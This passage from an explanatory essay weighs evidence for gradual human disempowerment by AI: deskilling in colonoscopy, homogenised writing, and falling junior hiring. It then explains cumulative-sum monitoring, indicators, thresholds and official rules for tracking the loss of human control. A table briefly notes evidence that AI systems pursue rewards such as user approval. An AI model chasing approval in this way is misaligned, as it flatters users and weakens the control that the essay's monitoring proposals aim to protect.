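Two of the study's four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, which sells Claude and held the data. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the paper that proposed gradual disempowerment. Anthropic would presumably prefer low figures, while supporters of the hypothesis might be quicker to see evidence for it. Outsiders can't check the private conversations, but the team published its prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots' conversations.

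### Doctors with and without AI

Loss of skill is easier to measure when there is a right answer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after, when the doctors were using it for other patients.

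*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, after only three months.

The gradual-harm view would predict this result if people stop looking carefully once a machine does the looking for them. But the patients in the second period may have been different, or something else may have changed at the centres. The study ran between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, so the second period fell in winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025),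 also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial then followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which each doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across, before the doctor used AI, while using it, and after stopping.

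| | Before AI | With AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The less experienced group's apparent improvement seems to come mostly from which doctors did the colonoscopies, since three with below-average detection rates did only 14 to 25 each in the last phase. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

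The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients and the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study also does not rule out a real decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced group extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

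A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over three years of using AI. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. But the doctors also gained three years of practice, which, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, could hide a loss of skill.

A temporary loss would be much less worrying than a permanent one. If loan officers regained their judgement after a few months without the system, the lender could reverse its automation fairly easily. But the Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and the Polish doctors were experienced. Proponents of the gradual-harm view worry more about people who never learn to work without AI, and neither study included any.

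### Whether writing is becoming more alike

An AI model can help every writer and still make their work as a whole less varied, a loss that no writer could notice by reading only their own work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different people's ideas were more similar. It also describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

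These studies compare writing with and without AI at a single point in time. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) provides the longest series over time, covering 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. If AI were making the papers more uniform, their vocabulary should have narrowed, their sentences become more similar in length, and the same phrases appeared in more of them.

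Shared four-word phrases were about a tenth more common in papers from 2021–2025 than in those from the decade before, even after the researchers removed words to do with AI. But the writing didn't become less varied on the other measures. One measure of the range of vocabulary rose by 18.9%, a measure of repetition fell by 12.7%, and the variation in sentence length hardly changed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have influenced the 2021 and 2022 papers. The researchers sensibly matched texts for length when they measured vocabulary. Length can also distort a common measure of similarity, according to the title of another paper, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026).

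*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found clearer signs of convergence, but most of it came before large language models. The researchers trained programs to guess scientists' native languages from their papers in English. The programs' scores fell by 10 to 12 percentage points from the oldest papers to the newest. The largest drop came around 2016, when neural translation software spread. The later drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

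Translation software is also AI, so someone who expects gradual harm could say that the process began years before anyone looked for it. The harmless explanation is that scientists who are not native speakers now write more fluent English, which probably gives their work a fairer hearing. Scientists may have as many different ideas as before, even if their English has become more alike. Neither series measured ideas, which matter more to the argument about culture.

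### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched measurement is of employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups.

After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

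By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is widening. The headline figures rose from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the first two came from a different method, so comparing successive releases would exaggerate the trend.

The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and dismissals did not increase. A slow harm could easily take this form, because people who aren't hired usually can't tell whether AI had anything to do with it. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

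Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly, so a company whose staff work from home has a reason to hire experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with. When occupations are ranked by how well they suit remote work and by how much AI can help with them, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77.

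Researchers used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the researchers considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

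The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause of the relative decline in junior hiring, which began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

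Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their data, using a measure of remote work that Lambert and Schindler gave them. The table shows how far employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
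| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Remote work accounts for only a small part of the gap here, and education for about half. The education result is hard to interpret. Something unrelated to AI may have made young graduates less attractive to employers, or AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. After all three adjustments, the result is no longer statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3, which is compatible with AI having caused all of the gap or none of it.

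The two teams also measured different things. One counted young people in work up to mid-2026, and the other measured the junior share of new hires up to 2025. A gap that is still widening in 2026 fits AI slightly better than remote work, since AI has kept improving while the big shift to remote work happened years ago. But a steady shortfall in hiring would also widen the employment gap for some time, as each small intake adds to the effect of the last. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on which workplaces actually use AI, which would help more than another ranking of occupations.

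Lambert and Schindler note that a lasting fall in junior hiring reduces the supply of experienced workers later on. For the gradual-harm view, the cause of that fall matters less than one might expect. A lender that stopped hiring beginners because of remote work would still have nobody to take over when its automated system failed.

### Use and influence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers had adopted AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) puts the number of users worldwide at over a billion, most commonly for writing, editing and generating ideas. Neither figure measures how much influence people have lost.

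A lender can use less AI than another and still have lost more control over its decisions. One lender's system might decide 90% of applications while its staff check samples, overrule mistakes and could take the work back within a month. Another's might decide only 30%, but nobody dares to overrule it or remembers how to do the work. To measure AI's influence, researchers would have to find out whether people's objections still change the outcome.

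The colonoscopy studies are relevant to this because doctors who can't find adenomas themselves are less able to notice when the AI misses one. The Claude study comes closer because it examines who is making the decision, but it covers only individuals and mostly measures potential rather than actual harm. Young people who can't find jobs lose income and perhaps bargaining power, but the payroll records don't show whether employers or politicians give them less attention as a result.

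The next table compares these measurements with Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It splits their third claim in two because the evidence for the two halves is so different.

| Claim | Data so far |
|---|---|
| Nothing guarantees that economies, states and cultures will serve people | No new data; the case is historical |
| They serve people partly because they need them | No new data; the best evidence is still the comparison with oil states |
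| AI is replacing human labour and thought | Some, from young workers and from users who hand over decisions, but the cause of the first is in dispute and the second is rare |
| People lose influence as a result | None |
| Existing systems reward things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards harder | Some for the reward, from user approval; the one test of a preference model found little push in either direction |
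| Trouble in one system spreads to the others | None |
| People end up unable to command resources | None, and total employment in the American payroll data was still growing |

The last claims describe late stages that nobody expects to see yet, so the lack of data on them is weak evidence against them. The lack of data on people's influence is a bigger problem for the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect AI to take over many tasks, so more evidence that it replaces workers would fit both views. They disagree about whether people will keep their influence after that happens. Researchers have proposed ways to measure this but have not yet collected the data.

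## How to assess a harm that arrives slowly

Somebody could collect the missing data, for example by checking every quarter how many of the lender's automated refusals were wrong. The figure would vary a little by chance, so the lender couldn't open an inquiry every time it rose. Factories have the same problem with machines that slowly wear out, and engineers have had a good method for dealing with it since the 1950s.

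### Adding up small excesses

The method is the cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. An inspector first fixes a baseline, which is the average reading while the process was working properly, and finds the standard deviation of the readings around it. Each new reading then becomes a number y, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline. The inspector subtracts an allowance, k, and adds the remainder to a running total, C, which can never fall below zero:

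Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

If the total passes a limit, h, the inspector raises an alarm. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in the total, and is usually half the size of the change the inspector wants to catch. The total stops at zero because years of good readings could otherwise cancel out a later deterioration. The method is routine and has an international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021).

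*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. Suppose 4% of the lender's refusals are wrong at first, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between quarters. The error rate then rises by 0.05 percentage points, or 0.05 standard deviations, each quarter.

If we ignore chance for now, the excess reaches 0.5 in quarter 10, which equals the allowance, so the total is still zero. Quarter 11 adds 0.05, quarter 12 adds 0.10, and the addition keeps growing by 0.05 each quarter. The total is 4.55 in quarter 23 and 5.25 in quarter 24, when the alarm goes off. A rule that requires one reading 3 standard deviations above the baseline would not trigger an alarm until quarter 60, nine years later.

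| | Quarter 10 | Quarter 24 | Quarter 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4.5% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Excess over the fixed baseline, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Running total with the fixed baseline | 0 | 5.25 (alarm) | Far past the limit |
| Excess over the rate four quarters earlier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Running total with the moving baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the lender compares each quarter with the one a year before. The excess stays at 0.2, which is less than the allowance, so the drift never raises an alarm however long it lasts. Keeping the old baseline is simpler than lowering the allowance to 0.1, which would let the total grow but would also let in more random variation.

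### The price in false alarms

Real readings vary by chance, so any rule will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The next table gives the average number of readings before an alarm, for rules that watch for changes in both directions. Most of the figures come from the textbook chapter. The row for a change of 0.25 standard deviations comes from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a blog post by the statistical software maker JMP.

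| Lasting change in the average | One reading 3 standard deviations out | Cumulative sum test |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative test catches small changes much sooner and gives slightly fewer false alarms. It is slower only for large changes, so inspectors often run the two rules together.

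With quarterly readings, one false alarm in 465 readings means one every 116 years for a single series. If forty lenders each ran the test on one series, there would be a false alarm somewhere about every three years. If each lender tracked ten series, there would be more than three a year, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A higher limit would reduce false alarms, but as the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) point out, it also makes detection slower.

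The figures are also correct only if the inspector knows the true baseline and standard deviation. According to the textbook, the usual advice is to estimate them from 25 groups of four or five readings. A lender with one figure a quarter would need at least 25 years to collect that many, though it could partly solve this by checking a sample every week before it automates very much. If it underestimates the normal variation, it will get more false alarms, and needless corrections can make the process more erratic. Social figures such as a lender's errors can also rise for several quarters in a row during a recession, whereas the calculations treat each reading as independent.

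The table covers a single lasting jump. R Documentation's *xDcusum.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces figures that F. F. Gan published in 1992 for a steady drift. With a different allowance and limit (0.25 and 8), a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per reading takes an average of 21.4 readings to detect, and a drift of 0.01 takes 52.

The simpler rule can also detect a drift early by chance, because the reading from an unusually bad quarter can cross the line long before the average does. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the simpler rule detects the faster drift after about 30 readings on average, not 60, and the slower one after about 90. So the cumulative test would alert the lender to the faster drift roughly two years sooner than the simpler rule, and to the slower one more than nine years sooner.

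The gain can be large in practice. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies a version of the test to maintenance records from escalators that were breaking down more often. The total triggered an alarm by the sixteenth observation, even under settings that would give a false alarm only about once every 3,000 readings. A rule based on single readings detected nothing, even when the researchers made it sensitive enough to give a false alarm once every 50 readings.

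Sharing data may help even more than choosing a better test. Suppose all forty lenders have the same slow drift, and an agency averages their error rates. Averaging forty independent figures divides the random variation by √40, or about 6.3, so a drift of 0.05 standard deviations for one lender becomes 0.32 for the average. Leaving chance aside again, the cumulative test now raises the alarm in quarter 7 instead of quarter 24, and even the simpler rule does so in quarter 10. The gain is smaller if the lenders all use the same software or suffer the same recession, because their variations no longer cancel out. Still, the potential gain is a good reason to make somebody responsible for tracking the national figure.

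After an alarm, the textbook suggests restarting the total at half the limit, in case the repair didn't work. A change of 1 standard deviation then takes about 6 readings to detect instead of 10, and false alarms are only slightly more frequent. Accepting the current error rate as the new baseline is dangerous. If the lender did that after every alarm and the drift continued, there would be five alarms in 30 years. The lender would find a rise of 1.2 points at each inquiry, while the error rate went from 4% to 10%.

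### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. They admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well the systems serve people. For example, nobody knows what share of a country's decisions people ought to make. An indicator can therefore show how far human influence has changed from a recorded starting point, but people still have to judge whether the change is bad.

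In the table, the indicators are theirs and the other columns are a rough assessment of each.

| Proposed indicator | Could anyone collect it now? | Who could hold the baseline? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes, and long records exist | Statistical offices | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| AI's share of GDP | Not directly, because national accounts don't separate it | Statistical offices | Companies could record AI's work as ordinary software |
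| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Partly, through surveys and audits | A regulator | A manager can sign whatever the AI recommends |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Only where payment records identify it | Central banks | Companies could add an approver who never refuses |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Roughly, from a sample | Libraries or universities | People hide their use of AI, and much work is mixed |
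| How many people have close relationships with AI, and how deep these are | Yes, through surveys | Statistical offices | A rise may mean that people have become less embarrassed |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, from published laws | Parliamentary archives | Laws can become more complex without AI |
| Whether voting and similar means still change outcomes | Only with years of data on opinion and policy | Universities | A government that shapes opinion will seem to follow it |

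Labour's share of American GDP is the easiest measure to start with, because it has stayed near 60% for so long that a small lasting fall should stand out. But the cumulative test would need about ten readings, or a decade of annual figures, to detect even a fall of one standard deviation. People would still have to work out whether AI had caused it.

AI's share of GDP could fall even as people relied on AI more. If AI did twice as much work at a quarter of the price, spending on it would halve. Counting tasks or decisions would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide whether approving a mortgage counts the same as approving an overdraft.

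Decisions are also hard to count, because a person can formally make a decision that software effectively determined. Suppose the lender's software recommends an answer for all 1,000 applications in a month, and an employee approves every recommendation. The records would show that people made all 1,000 decisions. Counting how often employees disagree with the software is better, but still ambiguous, since they may agree because the software is right.

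An auditor could test whether human supervision is weakening by planting errors. Suppose the auditor mixed 50 applications with deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal flow in the first year and again in the tenth. If staff caught 40 the first time but only 20 the second, their supervision would have weakened, even though a person still signed every decision. The auditor would have to keep the errors equally hard to spot and make sure staff couldn't tell which applications were planted. The test would also help with a question that Kulveit and colleagues leave open, how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

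For culture, Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of whether AI can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create new ideologies, and closer monitoring of how deployed systems affect users. Developers could run the tests before releasing a model, but the results would show what the model can do to people, not how much it has done. Only developers have most of the records needed for monitoring, as was the case in the study of Claude conversations.

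The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the law, but a government could easily reduce measured complexity without making the law easier to understand. For example, it might use AI to write short, clear sentences that interact in ways no official can follow. A more direct test would be to give officials and ordinary readers invented cases and ask them how the law applies. Repeating the same test every few years would show whether understanding is improving or declining.

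If money is short, it should go first to baselines that nobody can reconstruct later. These include how well today's loan officers judge applications unaided and how quickly a benefits agency could take its work back. Measuring the laws of 2020 can wait, because the texts will still exist.

The history of leaded petrol suggests that whoever keeps the baseline should not profit from the change. Outsiders must also be able to check the baseline. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings they used to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz think no comparable method yet exists for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. But reliance on AI is partly a fact about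 organisations, so auditors can check much of it without looking inside a model. They can read payrolls, sample decisions and watch what happens when somebody switches the system off.

### Thresholds, markers and totals

Figures are useful only if they change what somebody does. Fixing a threshold in advance is one way to make that more likely. While the automated share is still 10%, the lender's board could agree to stop at 60% unless an independent review approves more. Quinn recommended this sort of plan for the self-torturer.

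The threshold has to allow for the time it takes to respond. If the share rises by 8 points a year and the lender needs two years to train new loan officers, it should start training them at 44% to have them ready by 60%. If the rise takes time to detect, it should start even earlier. Allowing for response time would have made a great difference to the cod, where six years was too long.

The number will be partly arbitrary. Managers may come to treat everything below it as safe, or may stay at 59% by dividing one automated decision into several smaller ones. A threshold for the lender's ability to reverse the change would be harder to evade. The board could allow any amount of automation as long as enough staff pass an unaided test each year that they could take over within three months.

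The organisation should need someone else's agreement to change the threshold. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was its own policy. A legally binding rule is harder to change, although the companies it binds may lobby against it. A bad threshold may therefore last longer in law than it should.

Another practice is to publish a yes-or-no marker, such as whether the lender's staff still decide at least half of all applications. As with the frozen lake, this would probably make the change seem more serious but might also make it look sudden. If the AI's share of decisions starts at 10% and rises 2 points a quarter, the marker changes from yes in quarter 20 to no in quarter 21. Customers would ask what the lender did in quarter 21, even though the share rose by the same amount as in every other quarter.

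A false story like this could do damage, for instance if customers blamed a new chief executive for ten years of decisions, or if the board dismissed the concern because nothing unusual had happened. The lender should therefore publish the full series beside the marker. It is also better to base the marker on a real test, such as whether the branch could open on Tuesday without the system, than on a round number, such as half of all applications, because the test describes something that matters in itself.

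Reviewing the total change instead of the latest step is probably the most useful practice and also the easiest. Each proposal to automate more would have to state the automated share at the start, now and after the change. When the lender went from 48% to 50%, the committee would have seen that it was approving a total rise from 10% to 50%. It could then have asked whether it would accept the whole rise if somebody proposed it that day, which is similar in spirit to the reversal test.

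Cumulative review can mislead if the original year was a bad one, or if the business has changed so much that the comparison means little. If the lender used to offer only mortgages and now mostly offers small loans, a higher automated share could be sensible. The lender should then add a new baseline and keep publishing the old one. It could also report the share for each kind of loan, to show whether automation had increased or customers had just moved towards loans that were always automated.

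People's standards can drift even when the figures don't, so the review should also mix in some refusals from the first year. These measures make it harder for the committee to approve the whole change without considering it, though they don't force it to act.

### What official rules cover in 2026

Official bodies and AI companies already monitor AI for danger, and some of their work concerns slow harm. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, covers slow harm most fully. Its 2026 edition discusses effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including loss of skill and excessive reliance on AI. But the report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't require any organisation to keep a record.

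Its editions could still provide a baseline if each one published the same few indicators, measured in the same way.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force. Companies sign it voluntarily, but it gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The makers of the most capable models must assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, and the code mentions risks to democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power.

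Slow harm fits the code only in part. The code defines "loss of control" as people no longer being able to direct, change or shut down a model, and the lender could still do all three on the day it automated its last decision. The code lists speed of arrival among the features that may contribute to a serious risk, but it also lists compounding effects and harm that is difficult to reverse, which both fit a gradual loss of skill or influence very well. A company could therefore assess slow harm under the code, but it could also choose to concentrate on the four named risks.

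The code also requires companies to report serious incidents, but the lender's staff don't forget how to judge a loan on any particular day.

Developers' capability thresholds are even less suited to assessing slow harm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Staff test what a model can do, and a dangerous result triggers stronger safeguards. The result is the same whether one lender uses the model or all forty do, so it can't show how much society relies on it. Thresholds for automated AI research come closest to measuring this reliance, because they concern work that passes from people to AI inside the company.

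Another limitation is that these rules apply to one developer at a time. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of the software that lenders use. Each could truthfully report that if it withdrew its model, the lenders would switch to another and the national automated share would hardly change. No company would be responsible for the total. A financial regulator that collected figures from all the lenders would be much better placed to see that total.

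Developers can reasonably concentrate on sudden dangers, which they are well placed to test for and which may leave no time for correction. They also can't measure gradual effects on a bank's staff or a country's elections. That work would fall mostly to statistical offices and sector regulators, which could begin with familiar surveys and audits.

### What would count against slow harm

A sceptic may object that no evidence could count against the claim that AI is gradually disempowering people. Its proponents could say that AI has harmed people if they become poorer, that growth has hidden their loss of influence if they become richer, and that they have lost the standards by which to object if they are content.

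This is a fair complaint about careless versions of the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and apparent prosperity in the milder form of disempowerment, so neither is evidence for or against it. They need to make other predictions that could prove false.

Sienicki and Sienicki make this easier by splitting the process into stages. Authority passes to AI, people's real influence shrinks, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each stage needs separate evidence, and support for one does not establish the next. Blocking an essential stage also reduces the risk from the whole process, so several kinds of observation could count against it:

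- Regulators cap automation in several industries for a few years and then lift the cap, and the automated share stays where it was. This would count against steady pressure towards handing over authority.
- Staff in heavily automated organisations catch as many planted errors after ten years as they did at the start, and justified appeals succeed as often. People would then have kept their influence over individual decisions.
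- Governments that come to depend on taxes from AI companies stay as responsive to voters as similar governments that don't. This would count directly against the idea that states serve people partly because they need them.
- Organisations regularly switch their AI off for a month, and staff hired after automation do the work nearly as well as their predecessors did. The change would then still be reversible.

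One lender might pass every drill because it kept excellent staff while the rest of the industry did not, so researchers should choose organisations at random and include those that have automated most. They would also need to report failures, which a company might prefer to keep quiet.

A lack of alarms is evidence against a harm only if the test would probably have detected that harm. With quarterly readings, the cumulative sum test takes about two and a half years on average to detect a lasting change of 1 standard deviation, but about 35 years to detect a change of 0.25. Ten years without an alarm would be good evidence against the larger change but very little evidence against the smaller one. Before collecting any data, those who expect the harm and those who doubt it should agree on the smallest change that would matter and how long the test needs to run. Otherwise the doubters can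 rule out the harm too soon, and the others can always say it is still too small to detect.

The same records could also count against the view that societies correct slow harms, by showing that people noticed a harm but didn't correct it. This would be the case if alarms went off in many industries and independent inquiries confirmed that people were losing the ability to supervise AI, but ten years later hardly any organisation had changed course.

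The sceptic is partly right, because nobody can observe in advance that a loss is permanent, and by the time this is certain, it is too late to use the evidence. Drills are the best substitute, because a lender that switches off its system for a drill can find out now whether its staff can still do the work.
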